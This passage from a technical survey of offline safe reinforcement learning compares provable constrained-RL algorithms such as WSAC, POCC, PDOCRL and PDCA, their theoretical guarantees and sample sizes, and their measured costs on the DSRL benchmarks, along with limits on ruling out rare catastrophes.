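To get zero violation, Hong and Tewari tighten the threshold, as DPDL and PDCA do. The required sample size stays of the same order, but the log must also cover the best policy for a threshold lowered by the whole Slater margin. In the machine example with τ = 1/4, that is the careful policy.

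### A reference policy in place of prices

Wei and colleagues drop the price player. Their algorithm, Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC), uses a fixed λ and takes as input a reference policy π_ref, which it must be able to query in any state. In each round it trains a pessimistic reward critic f and a pessimistic cost critic g, much as PDCA does. The policy then takes a low-regret step on the score

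f(s, a) − λ · max( 0, g(s, a) − g(s, π_ref) )

which penalises an action only if it looks more costly than the average choice of π_ref in the same state.

Because there is no Lagrange multiplier to adjust, the proof only requires comparing each intermediate policy with π_ref, not determining whether that policy meets the threshold. The critics can make this comparison using data that cover only π_ref.

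The theorem assumes that the function classes contain the reward and cost value functions of every policy in Π, and that W contains the density ratio of π_ref. With probability at least 1−δ, the returned mixture then satisfies

J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π_ref) − ε

J_c(π̂) ≤ J_c(π_ref) + ε + 1/( λ(1−γ)² )

Here ε combines an optimisation error, which shrinks with the number of rounds, and a statistical error of order

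( C/(1−γ)² ) · √( log(|F||Π||W|/δ) / n )

plus a term in 1/n. C bounds the root mean square of the density ratios in W.

The threshold τ appears in neither inequality, and the theorem does not assume that π_ref meets it. If the reference policy's expected cost exceeds τ by 0.1, the learned policy's may too, even with unlimited data. The last term also matters for long horizons, because at γ = 0.99 keeping it below 1 requires a λ of at least 10,000. A large λ widens the range of the scores, so the policy player needs more rounds to reach the same optimisation error.

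The behaviour policy is a natural reference because its density ratio is 1 everywhere, so every log covers it. Wei and colleagues call their guarantee safe robust policy improvement: apart from error terms, the learned policy's reward is at least the behaviour policy's, and its cost is no higher. The guarantee holds for any weight β ≥ 0 on the critics' Bellman errors, and its error vanishes as the log grows if β grows more slowly than √n. In the machine example, the coin-tossing operator earns a reward of 1 at a cost of exactly 1/4. WSAC's theorem therefore guarantees a reward of about 1 within the cost limit, while the optimal policy earns 3/2.

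Setting π_ref = π⋆ would give a guarantee of the usual form, and Wei and colleagues use this choice to claim an optimal rate under single-policy coverage. But the algorithm queries π_ref in every round, so the user would already need to have the policy that the algorithm is supposed to find.

A reference policy that randomises also causes a problem. The optimal policy for the machine runs it with probability 1/3 when it is hot. Running then has a higher expected cost than the policy's average over running and resting, so WSAC penalises an action that the reference policy takes. With a large λ, WSAC converges to the careful policy, whose reward is 4/3 instead of 3/2, contrary to the bound on reward. Wei and colleagues start from an optimisation problem that penalises the policy's average cost instead. Penalising the average cost in each state during the policy step would avoid the problem.

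Wei and colleagues also conjecture that primal-dual methods require all-policy coverage. They cite a 2022 result by Cui and Du that covering a single policy is not enough to solve a two-player game from offline data. Hong and Tewari's algorithm is a counterexample for linear models, and the last of the four papers gives one for general function classes. A CMDP is easier than a general game because the Lagrange multipliers don't affect which states the system visits.

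### Relaxed flow equations

Zhang and colleagues return to the linear program and allow the objective and the constraint to be any convex functions of the occupancy measure. In one of their examples, the agent tries to match how often an expert visits each state while staying out of a forbidden region. An ordinary CMDP is the case where both functions are linear.

The POCC algorithm searches over density ratios w in a class W under two relaxed constraints. The total violation of the flow equations across all states may be at most ζ, and the estimated cost may exceed the threshold by at most κ. Both allowances shrink as 1/√n and are meant to be just large enough for the density ratio of π⋆ to satisfy both constraints. POCC alternates between gradient steps on w and steps on two multipliers, one for each constraint.

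The algorithm never evaluates an intermediate policy, because the estimated cost of w is an average over the log. Only at the end does it turn w into a policy. If the violations of the flow equations add up to ζ, the occupancy of that policy differs from the one described by w by at most ζ/(1−γ) in total. For a CMDP this leads to

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + order of ( B_w/(1−γ)² ) · √( log(|W||X|/δ) / n )

plus an optimisation error. B_w is the largest value of any ratio in W, and X is a second function class.

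The 1/(1−γ) improvement in rate that Zhang and colleagues report over PDCA and DPDL disappears when all three rates are put in the same units, because Zhang and colleagues include the factor (1−γ) in their totals and the other two papers do not. Their statistical term does have the advantage of containing no factor 1/φ.

The assumption about the class X is demanding. For every w in W, X must contain the function that is 1 in states where the flow is too high and −1 where it is too low, and this function depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The relaxed constraint is also poorly suited to large state spaces. Its definition uses the true transition probabilities, although the paper says that the dataset determines all its parameters. It also sums deviations over states, so if nearly every logged state is different, even the behaviour policy's own ratio has a total deviation of order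 1, far above ζ. Measuring only the deviations that functions in X can detect would fix this.

POCC worked well in a small state space. Zhang and colleagues changed FrozenLake so that the agent could climb out of a hole. They set the cost limit to 0 and collected 200 trajectories of at most 50 steps. POCC found the optimal path even when the behaviour policy was completely random. COptiDICE found a safe path in only about half of its runs when the log came from a half-optimal, half-random policy.

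To get the policy from w, POCC uses

π̂(a | s) ∝ w(s, a) π_D(a | s)

which requires the behaviour policy π_D. If it is unknown, Zhang and colleagues estimate it by counting how often each action occurs in each state. This is easy on an 8 × 8 grid, but for a camera image that occurs once, the count assigns probability 1 to the one logged action.

### Good density ratios, bad policies

COptiDICE avoids this problem with weighted behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions in proportion to their estimated density ratios. It picks the policy in Π with the highest

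(1/n) Σ_j w(s_j, a_j) log π(a_j | s_j)

Ko and colleagues show that this can fail however large the log is. In their example a run lasts one step and starts in an "idle" or a "key" state with equal probability. In the idle state the action doesn't matter. In the key state action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns nothing. All four pairs are equally common in the data distribution, and Π contains two policies:

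| State, action | Estimated density ratio | Probability under good policy | Probability under bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle, 0 | 2 − 1/n | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| idle, 1 | 1/n | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| key, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/7 |
| key, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/7 |

The good policy earns 1/2, which is optimal, and the bad one earns 1/14. The estimated ratios also give an optimal policy when combined with the true data distribution. Weighted cloning favors the good policy on average over the data distribution, but only by (log 7)/(2n). On an actual log, it picks the bad one whenever (idle, 0) occurs more often than (key, 1). This happens with probability at least 1/4 for every n, and the probability approaches 1/2 as n grows.

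The example has no constraint, but suppose action 0 in the key state causes an accident with a cost of 1. The estimated ratios put no weight on that state-action pair, so the estimated cost is 0, but the cloned policy has an expected cost of 3/7.

The ratios belong to an optimal policy that nearly always takes action 0 in the idle state, and the failure depends on this policy being outside the policy class Π. Cloning therefore has to trade a good fit in the idle state against a good fit in the key state. If Π did contain the policy, cloning would find it unless the log were very small. With neural networks, though, a user can't easily check whether Π contains it.

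### Two copies of the occupancy

Ko and colleagues' algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids extraction by making the policy a variable of the optimisation. The theory below is from the May 2026 version of their paper.

In the linear program, the occupancy measure does two jobs. It determines the expected cost, which the learner can estimate by reweighting the log, and it determines the policy, for which the learner also has to know the data distribution. Ko and colleagues give each job its own copy, μ and ν, and add the constraint μ = ν. The flow equation now links the copies:

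Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1−γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s', a') μ(s', a')

They then define ν(s, a) as π(a | s) times the right-hand side of the flow equation. The equation therefore holds for every μ and π, and the policy does not need to be extracted.

Only μ = ν and the cost limits remain as constraints. The first gets a multiplier Q(s, a) for each pair and the others get the usual prices. Writing μ as w · d^D and assuming a single starting state s_0 gives

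L(w, π; Q, λ) = (1−γ) Q(s_0, π) + E_D( w(s, a) ( r − Σ_i λ_i c_i + γQ(s', π) − Q(s, a) ) ) + (1−γ) Σ_i λ_i τ_i

which the learner can estimate from the log. Gabbianelli and colleagues introduced this form for linear models, and Hong and Tewari's algorithm uses it with the feature average u in place of w.

Four players take part in each round. The first two try to raise L and the other two try to lower it:

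1. The w-player takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto the convex hull of W.
2. The policy player takes a natural policy gradient step, as in PDCA, using the previous round's Q.
3. The Q-player picks the function in F that makes L lowest.
4. The price player follows PDCA's all-or-nothing rule, with the budget B = 1 + 1/φ.

After T rounds, PDOCRL returns an equal mixture of its policies.

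The price player computes each constraint's excess from E_D( w c_i ), the reweighted average of the logged costs. Unlike PDCA's price player, it does not estimate the current policy's cost.

PDOCRL also needs less computation than PDCA and WSAC in one respect. The critics in PDCA and WSAC have to minimise over F a quantity that is itself a maximum over W, whereas each step of PDOCRL is a standard problem, such as minimising a linear expression over F. Ko and colleagues call this "oracle efficient", which assumes that each standard problem can be solved. If F is a class of neural networks, even a linear expression can be hard to minimise exactly. Wei and colleagues describe WSAC as computationally efficient because it has no inner loop for Lagrange multipliers or for policy evaluation.

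### The cost of a policy that the log does not cover

With w and π chosen separately, the weights may describe a cheap policy while π is expensive. Two identities explain why this can't go unnoticed. L equals

(1−γ) ( J_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i ( J_{c_i}(π) − τ_i ) )

if w is the density ratio of π, whatever Q is. It also has this value if Q is the true value function of π for the reward r − Σ λ_i c_i, whatever w is. In the second case the Bellman equation makes the bracket after w average to zero at every state-action pair, so the weights have nothing to act on.

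The always-run policy and the cautious operator's log, where reweighting alone always gives a cost of 0, show the second identity at work. Estimate (1−γ)J_c instead by

(1−γ) Q(s_0, π) + E_D( w(s, a) ( c + γQ(s', π) − Q(s, a) ) )

with the true cost function of always-run, which is 1 at (cool, run), 2 at (hot, run) and 1/2 at the other two pairs. The bracket is 0 at every logged tuple. The estimate is therefore (1/2) · 1 = 0.5, which is correct, although nobody in the log ever ran a hot machine.

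The learner can't tell from this log that the value at (hot, run) is 2. It doesn't need to, because the Q-player picks the function in F that minimizes L. If F contains the true function, this choice never makes the combination of w and π look better than π really is.

The bound on cost follows from a near saddle point. Let x be the largest amount by which π̂ exceeds any threshold. The Q-player and the price player could reply to π̂ with its true value function and the full price on that constraint, which would reduce the value of the game, divided by 1−γ, to J_r(π̂) − Bx. The other side can secure at least J_r(π⋆) by playing π⋆ and its density ratio. With an error of ξ, this gives

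J_r(π⋆) ≤ J_r(π̂) − Bx + ξ

For PDCA, x is therefore at most ξ/(B − Λ), where Λ is the sum of the optimal Lagrange multipliers. With the value of B chosen here, x is at most ξ.

The argument uses the density ratio of π⋆, not that of π̂. The statistical error also doesn't depend on how well the log covers π̂. When the bracket contains π̂'s true value function, it has mean zero given (s, a), so its weighted average over n tuples is small for any weights bounded by C*.

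However, F has to contain the true value functions of whichever policy comes out. Since π̂ could be any policy in Π, Ko and colleagues assume this for all of them. In terms of costs, and up to an added constant, F must contain

Q_r^π and Q_r^π − B Q_{c_i}^π for every π in Π and every constraint i

Intermediate values of λ need no further functions, because L is linear in Q and λ together. This assumption is weaker than completeness but still strong. It requires F to contain the value functions of dangerous policies, which can't be checked from the log if nobody tried those policies.

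### Saddle points that are not solutions

Ko and colleagues show that it isn't enough for F to contain the optimal value functions. In their example, γ = 1/2 and transitions are deterministic. From the start, "left" leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and "right" leads to a second choice. There, "left" leads to a state that gives a reward of 2 per step forever, and "right" leads to one that gives no reward.

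Going left at once and going right then left are both optimal, each with a discounted reward of 1. The policy π⋆ always goes left, while the bad policy goes right twice and earns 0. The class of occupancy measures contains only the occupancy measure of π⋆, Π contains both policies, and F contains the optimal value functions for every value of the Lagrange multiplier. The bad policy is nevertheless part of an exact saddle point.

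This happens because the occupancy of π⋆ puts no weight on the state where the bad policy's second move differs from the good one. The optimal value function assumes a good second move and gives both starting actions the same value, so the bad policy's first move appears as good as the alternative. Adding the bad policy's own value function to F removes the problem, because the Q-player can then reduce L to 0.

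Every policy in this example is feasible, so the false solution only loses reward. It becomes unsafe if every state has the same reward and the last state has a cost of 1 per step. The same reasoning then gives a saddle point with the bad policy, whose expected cost is now 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. With τ = 0.1, the algorithm could solve its optimisation problem exactly, with unlimited data, and still return a policy with five times the allowed cost.

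An alternative is to penalise density ratios that differ from 1, which makes the best ratio unique. The 2022 work on realizability and single-policy concentrability used this penalty for learning without constraints, at its slower 1/ε⁶ rate. Ko and colleagues leave open whether an iterative method could work with value functions for only a single policy.

### PDOCRL's error bound

With enough rounds, PDOCRL's mixture satisfies J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π⋆) − ε and J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε with probability at least 1−δ. For discounted totals scaled by (1−γ), the short form of the theorem gives the error as C*√(log(m|W||Π||F|/δ)/n), where m is the number of constraints. The full version multiplies this by 1/φ + 1/(1−γ).

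That sum should be a product. The proof bounds every function in F by 1/(1−γ), but F has to contain Q_r^π − BQ_{c_i}^π, which can be about 1/φ times larger. The paper's own assumption on F allows for this, while the lemma behind the theorem does not. With the correct bound, and without the factor (1−γ) in the totals, the error is of order

( C* / ( φ(1−γ)² ) ) · √( log(m|W||Π||F|/δ) / n )

At γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.1, the correction multiplies the required number of tuples by about 80. With the correction, the data requirement has the same powers of φ, 1−γ and ε as PDCA's. PDOCRL therefore improves on PDCA in what the log must cover. It measures coverage by the largest density ratio, whereas PDCA used the root mean square. The user must know an upper bound on C* and a lower bound on φ. As with PDCA, log |Π| may also grow with the number of rounds.

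Without constraints, the algorithm competes with any policy whose density ratio is in W. With constraints, the theorem requires the ratio of an optimal policy, but the argument above also gives something weaker. If W contains only the ratio of some feasible policy π_c, then J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π_c) − ξ and

x ≤ ( J_r(π⋆) − J_r(π_c) + ξ ) / ( B − Λ )

The cautious operator's log covers the careful policy but not the optimal one. With B = 9, the excess cost is then at most (1/6 + ξ)/(9 − 2/3), or about 0.02 if ξ is small. A larger B would lower this bound further but increase the statistical error.

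In Ko and colleagues' tests on eight simulated robot tasks, PDOCRL had an average cost of 0.30 times the limit, while a variant that extracts its policy from density ratios averaged 1.96 times the limit.

### The provable methods since 2019

In the table, "value functions" means those of every candidate policy. For the 2019 method, the error in the near-feasible bound also depends on the budget B.

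| Method | What the log must cover | Representation assumption | Computation | Extra knowledge needed | Bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, 2019 | Every sequence of policies | Completeness for every policy and price | Series of regressions | None | Near-feasible |
| PEDI, 2021 | π⋆, for a useful bound | Linear-kernel model with known features | Backward planning in each round | Slater constant | Near-feasible |
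| DPDL, 2022 | π⋆ and a policy with slack | None (finite table) | One pass of simple updates | φ, and a bound on C* or a search for one | Exact |
| PDCA, 2023 | Every policy | Value functions; density ratio of π⋆ | Min-max problem for each critic | φ; an accurate evaluation procedure | Near-feasible; exact if W also contains the ratio of a stricter policy |
| Hong and Tewari, 2024 | π⋆, in pairs or in features | Linear MDP with known features | Efficient | C* and φ | Near-feasible; exact if the log also covers a stricter policy |
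| WSAC, Wei and colleagues, 2024 | π_ref | Value functions; density ratio of π_ref | Min-max problem for each critic | π_ref, in every state | Cost of π_ref plus an error |
| POCC, Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | π⋆ | Density ratio of π⋆; a sign function for every ratio in W | Gradient steps | Behaviour policy; a bound on C* | Near-feasible |
| PDOCRL, Ko and colleagues, 2026 version | π⋆ | Value functions, also combined at full price; density ratio of π⋆ | Efficient, given standard oracles | C* and φ | Near-feasible |

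## Measured costs on benchmarks, 2022–2026

The theorems rarely give a useful bound for a log of realistic size. With γ = 0.99, a margin φ of 0.1 and good coverage, PDCA's bound requires more than 10^10 tuples to keep the error in J_c to at most 1. To see how the methods behave with less data, researchers train them on a log from a simulated task and measure the learned policy's cost in the simulator.

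Experiments on PDCA, WSAC, PDOCRL and several newer methods measure cost using DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). Liu and colleagues published this collection of logs and reference results in 2023, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### How DSRL measures cost

Many of its tasks come from Bullet Safety Gym, a physics simulator with four robots: a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". Each robot has two tasks, Circle and Run. In Circle, it earns reward for moving fast and close to a boundary, and incurs a cost when it leaves the safe zone. In Run, it earns reward for travelling down an avenue and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Reward and cost therefore conflict, which they hardly did in FrozenLake.

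Liu and colleagues built the DSRL logs by training many policies under different cost limits and merging their trajectories. They then filtered out redundant trajectories, as Hong and colleagues describe. Each log therefore contains competent behaviour at several levels of cost, whereas a log from a single operator would usually cover a much narrower range.

The standard protocol trains a method at three cost limits with three random seeds each, runs each of the nine policies for 20 episodes, and averages the results. The normalized cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so a value of 1 means the cost equals the limit. The normalized reward is scaled so that the lowest reference reward for the task is 0 and the highest is 1, and a policy that earns less than the lowest gets a negative score.

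Averaging normalized costs over several limits can hide violations. The Bullet tasks use limits of 10, 20 and 40. A method that ignores the limit and always returns a policy with a cost of 17 has normalized costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425. Their average is 0.99, which is below 1, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

These limits are also far too high to bound the probability of a catastrophe. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 10 allows ten unsafe steps in every episode. The inequality P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E(N), where N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, is informative only when E(N) is below 1, which at this limit means a normalized cost below 0.1.

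### PDOCRL on eight tasks

Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on all eight Bullet tasks and took the results for the other methods from the DSRL paper. The averages are:

| Method | Theorem on expected cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDOCRL | Yes, near-feasible | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour cloning, safe data only | No | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | No | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| CPQ | No finite-sample bound | 0.33 | 1.12 |
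| COptiDICE | No | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | No | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| Behaviour cloning, all data | No | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | No | 0.48 | 3.80 |

Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ) is a method from Xu and colleagues. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) generates actions to match a requested reward and cost. BCQ and BEAR are offline methods that keep the policy close to the logged actions, and their Lagrangian versions add a penalty for cost.

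PDOCRL was the only method with an average cost below 1 on every task, but it earned little reward on four of the eight: 0.10 on DroneRun, 0.03 on AntRun, 0.00 on AntCircle and −0.26 on DroneCircle. Its measured cost was 0.00 on both ant tasks, which a robot can achieve by standing still, since it then neither speeds nor leaves the safe zone. Imitating only safe trajectories, the simplest way to use the cost labels, earned much more reward on average and still had an average cost below 1.

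PDOCRL's cost was 0.86 ± 0.82 on BallRun and 0.84 ± 1.01 on DroneRun. The spreads are presumably standard deviations over the nine runs. Nine numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.53, so at least one run on each task must also have exceeded its limit.

It is also unclear which cost limits PDOCRL used. The paper's appendix lists 20, 40 and 80 for all methods, but Hong and colleagues and Wei and colleagues give the benchmark's limits for Bullet tasks as 10, 20 and 40, and the scores they quote for older methods match those in the PDOCRL paper. If PDOCRL did train with the higher limits, its normalized costs would double under the benchmark's limits, to 0.60 on average and about 1.7 on BallRun and DroneRun. This correction is rough, because PDOCRL might have learned more cautious policies with stricter limits. The appendix may also misstate the limits, since it lists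 10 evaluation episodes for PDOCRL where the main text lists 20.

The same paper tested the claim that extracting a policy from density ratios is unreliable. The variant with extraction had an average reward of −0.22 and an average cost of 1.96. It exceeded the limit on five tasks, most of all on CarRun, where its cost was 4.63, compared with 0.11 for PDOCRL. On the two ant tasks, it stayed within the limit and earned slightly more reward than PDOCRL. The experiment supports the theoretical argument on most tasks but doesn't show that extraction always fails.

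### PDCA and WSAC

PDCA also has a theorem that its cost nearly meets the limit, but Hong and colleagues measured costs of more than twice the limit on several tasks. The table compares their results with those of the other provable methods and of CPQ. Each entry gives reward, then cost.

| Task | PDCA | WSAC | PDOCRL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.55, 3.38 | – | 0.48, 0.86 | 0.22, 1.27 |
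| BallCircle | 0.63, 2.29 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.21 | 0.64, 0.76 |
| CarCircle | 0.22, 2.42 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.63, 0.11 | 0.71, 0.33 |
| AntRun | 0.28, 0.93 | – | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| AntCircle | 0.22, 3.53 | – | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

On BallCircle and CarCircle, CPQ earned more reward than PDCA at a much lower cost, although PDCA has a proof behind it and no theorem bounds CPQ's cost on a finite log.

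Part of PDCA's excess cost may come from including policies from early in training, before the penalty on constraint cost had much effect. Hong and colleagues saved the policy every 2,500 iterations and averaged the results of the 40 saved policies equally, because the theorem covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds.

PDCA did better on the tasks that Lee and colleagues had used for COptiDICE in 2022. These come from the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety conditions. Hong and colleagues generated their own data, collecting 1,000 trajectories from each of three policies trained with different penalties on cost. PDCA outperformed COptiDICE on Cartpole. On Quadruped the two earned similar rewards, but COptiDICE tended to exceed the cost limit. On Walker and Humanoid they performed about equally. The team used only five runs for each evaluation of a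 policy.

Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on BallCircle, CarCircle and two harder tasks, PointButton and PointPush, in which a small robot must press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Averaged over three limits, WSAC's cost was between 0.51 and 0.61 on each task. Its rewards on the harder tasks were low, at 0.11 and 0.07. WSAC was the only method that met the limit on PointButton, but on PointPush five of the seven methods in the comparison also met it and earned higher rewards than WSAC.

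In another experiment, on a small tabular problem with a cost limit of 0.1, WSAC stayed within the limit even when the behaviour policy did not. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because it only guarantees a cost close to that of the reference policy.

In an ablation on the tabular problem, the full WSAC algorithm had an average cost of 0.014 and an average reward of 0.788. Without the term that penalises weighted Bellman errors, the cost rose to 0.323 and the reward fell to 0.684. WSAC also penalises actions that look more costly than the reference policy's. The proof relies on this penalty and the paper credits it with raising the reward, but removing it left both of the full algorithm's averages unchanged to three decimal places.

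### From the theorem to the code

In all three cases, the program that produced the benchmark results differs from the algorithm in the theorem.

The theorems assume that the algorithm solves certain optimisation problems exactly or with low regret. The implementations instead train neural networks with small gradient steps on random batches of the dataset. PDOCRL, for example, takes one step per batch for each of the density ratio, the policy, the value function and the Lagrange multiplier. Nobody has shown that this procedure, when used with neural networks, reaches the approximate saddle point that the proof requires.

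PDOCRL and WSAC also return the last policy instead of the mixture. Ko and colleagues report that the last policy works well in practice, but their theorem doesn't apply to it. In the machine example, the last policy could be always-run, whose cost is four times the limit.

WSAC's program also replaces the weighted averages of Bellman errors with the average squared error, which brings back the bias that makes completeness necessary.

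PDOCRL's program also replaces the policy's value at the starting state, a term in the Lagrangian, with its average value over all the states in the batch. If many of those states come from late in an episode, the program solves a problem with different starting conditions.

Researchers also set by hand the constants that the theorems take as known:

- PDOCRL clips density ratios at 10, whatever the true coverage coefficient of the optimal policy is.
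- Its Slater margin is set to 1.0. In the units of the theorem, a margin of 1 is possible only if the limit excludes no policy at all.
- WSAC's λ stays between 1 and 20. With γ = 0.99, the term 1/(λ(1−γ)²) in its cost bound is then at least 500, although J_c can't exceed 100.
- WSAC also raises its cost estimates by an extra amount, between 28 and 32 depending on the task, when it updates the policy.

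Hyperparameter settings can matter more than the theory behind the method. Wei and colleagues use different values for different tasks, and Hong and colleagues searched over 2, 5 and 10 for PDCA's budget B. Researchers usually compare settings by training a policy with each and running it in the simulator, which a user who has only a log can't do. The user could estimate each policy's cost from the log, but choosing the lowest estimate creates a selection effect, because that estimate may be low partly by chance. Choosing by simulator runs has a milder version of the same problem, since the lowest measured cost may partly reflect a lucky set of episodes.

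The logs are also much smaller than the theorems require. The Real-World RL logs had 3,000 trajectories, or 3 million tuples even at 1,000 steps each, which is thousands of times fewer than the requirement at the start of this section. A low measured cost in these experiments is therefore evidence that the program works on that task, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, nor do PDCA's high costs refute its theorem.

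### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Lagrangian methods for being unstable in practice, or so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Their algorithm, O3SRL, keeps the penalty on cost but chooses its weight from a short list, using a bandit algorithm that learns from experience which option to try next. A standard offline method then trains the policy for a few gradient steps with that weight. Even two possible weights worked well on DSRL tasks, and using more than five improved results little. Chemingui and colleagues report that O3SRL reliably met tight cost limits while earning high rewards.

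O3SRL comes with a theorem, though not directly about cost. It shows that the general version of the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium between the policy and the price, with an error of

ε = ε_RL(n) + R_T/T

where ε_RL(n) is the error of the offline learning method on n tuples and R_T is the price player's total regret over T rounds. By the argument used for PDCA, the excess over the cost limit is then at most 2ε/(C − λ⋆), where C is the highest price allowed and λ⋆ is the optimal price.

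That bound requires C to be above λ⋆. Chemingui and colleagues incorrectly argue that any positive C gives an equivalent problem. In the machine example with τ = 1/4, λ⋆ is 2/3. If the multiplier is capped at C = 1/2, always-run has the highest score at every allowed multiplier, so the exact equilibrium is always-run with a multiplier of 1/2, and its cost is four times the limit.

The theorem also assumes away much of the difficulty of offline learning. The price player's regret depends on the true cost of each intermediate policy, and the paper avoids a separate evaluation step by assuming that the offline learning method also returns an unbiased estimate of its policy's value. Without all-policy coverage, PDCA couldn't get such an estimate for policies that the log covers poorly.

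Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that their method, FOCAL, met the cost limits on every DSRL task they evaluated and earned rewards competitive with or higher than those of other methods. FOCAL uses the logged data to estimate whether some policy could avoid all future violations from a given state. If so, training pushes the policy towards higher reward, and otherwise towards smaller violations. In both cases, FOCAL keeps the policy's actions close to the logged ones and uses no penalty weight to trade reward against cost.

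FOCAL aims for no violations from any state where that is possible, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. Its theory, however, concerns the training process. A common way to derive a policy from value estimates is to weight logged actions exponentially by their estimated advantage. Keswani and colleagues show that the variance of this method's updates grows exponentially with the estimation error, while the variance of FOCAL's updates grows only linearly with the variance of that error. They also bound how far training moves an action from the logged one and how high the new action's estimated hazard can be. If that estimate is wrong, these results do not limit the true cost.

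### What 20 episodes can show

PDCA's high average cost on BallRun, 3.38, is unlikely to be due to bad luck, because it comes from nine training runs with 20 episodes for each saved policy. Twenty episodes are also enough to measure a cost that varies little between episodes. For example, if the cost averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 1.1, so the expected cost is clearly below a limit of 20.

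An average cost measured over a few episodes can be low because no rare failures occurred in them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the rest. Its expected cost is 25, which exceeds a limit of 20. The probability that 20 episodes contain no failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and in that case the measured cost is 0.

The evidence is weaker if the cost is an indicator for a catastrophe. A policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe per episode completes 20 episodes without one 82% of the time. At 95% confidence, 20 episodes without a catastrophe rule out only probabilities above 14%, and 10 episodes only those above 26%. Pooling all nine runs gives 180 episodes and lowers the bound to 1.7%, but this bound applies to the average of nine different policies, one of which could be much more dangerous than the others.

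| Catastrophe probability to rule out | Clean episodes needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Running 30,000 episodes may be feasible in a simulator but usually isn't with patients or vehicles, and offline learning is meant to avoid such trials.

The three seeds don't test the confidence parameter δ, because δ applies to newly drawn logs and the benchmark trains every seed on the same log. Testing δ would require many logs from the same source, with a new policy trained on each.

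## Limits when the catastrophe is rare or absent from the data

A limit on catastrophes has to be far lower than the benchmark limits. If a run with a catastrophe incurs a single cost of 1, and the designer accepts a catastrophe in one run out of 100, then τ is 0.01, ignoring discounting. The theorems hold for thresholds this small, but the papers don't give the sample sizes they would require. The sample sizes below follow directly from the published bounds.

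### Sample sizes for a small threshold

In Hong and colleagues' units, the margin φ is at most (1−γ)τ because costs can't be negative, and it equals (1−γ)τ only if some policy never causes a catastrophe. The error ε must also be smaller than τ, or the bound τ + ε allows at least twice the intended probability of catastrophe.

With the largest possible φ, the sample size for PDCA becomes

C² log( m|F||Π||W|/δ ) / ( (1−γ)⁶ τ² ε² )

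For γ = 0.9, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, this bound requires 4 × 10^14 tuples, leaving out the constant, the coverage coefficient and the logarithm. If ε stays at half of τ, the requirement grows as 1/τ⁴, so lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 requires 10,000 times as much data. PDCA's other bound, which does not use the margin, requires 1.6 × 10^15 tuples for τ = 0.01.

These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Chen, Zhang and Wen's lower bound for finite tables doesn't contain φ, and at ε = 0.005 it comes to 4 × 10^7 times N C*.

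Most of the 4 × 10^14 tuples are needed for the reward guarantee. The theorem uses the same ε for reward and cost, so it requires the reward to be within 0.005 of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 10. With a budget of B = 2/φ, the excess cost is at most φξ, where ξ is the error of the near saddle point. Keeping the excess below 0.005 then takes about 1.6 × 10^9 tuples, but the bound on lost reward rises to 5, half the maximum total reward.

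By comparison, 299 independent clean runs of one fixed policy are enough to rule out a catastrophe probability above 1% at 95% confidence. A policy must be well within that limit to be likely to pass, since one with a true probability of 0.5% completes all 299 runs cleanly only 22% of the time. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because PDCA's theorem covers a policy that the algorithm picks from a large class using data from other policies, and it also bounds that policy's reward. Testing can also cause harm, since a policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe per run would cause about three catastrophes in 299 runs on average.

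With a good simulator, testers can reduce the number of runs they need. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that plain repeated simulation is inefficient for well-designed systems because they rarely fail, so many evaluators steer the simulated environment towards failures instead. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), an adversary controls the environment's transitions and learns which sequences of events lead to failure. A fixed log doesn't allow this, because testers can't steer an environment that has already been recorded.

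### Two environments with the same log

More data doesn't help if a dangerous action is missing from the log. Suppose a run lasts one step and offers two routes. The usual route earns 1/2 and is harmless. The shortcut earns 1 and is harmless in world A, but in world B it always ends in a catastrophe. The log contains only the usual route.

Every possible log has the same probability in both worlds, so any algorithm returns each policy with the same probability in both. Let q be the probability that the returned policy takes the shortcut. In world B its expected cost is q. If the algorithm guarantees J_c ≤ τ + ε there with confidence 1−δ, then q is at most τ + ε with the same confidence in world A, where the policy loses a reward of

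(1 − q)/2 ≥ (1 − τ − ε)/2

For τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, that is 0.49 out of a possible 1. An algorithm that does better in world A must violate its guarantee in world B, however large the log is. Giving the learner the cost function removes the problem in this example, but not in a longer one where the worlds differ in where the shortcut leads.

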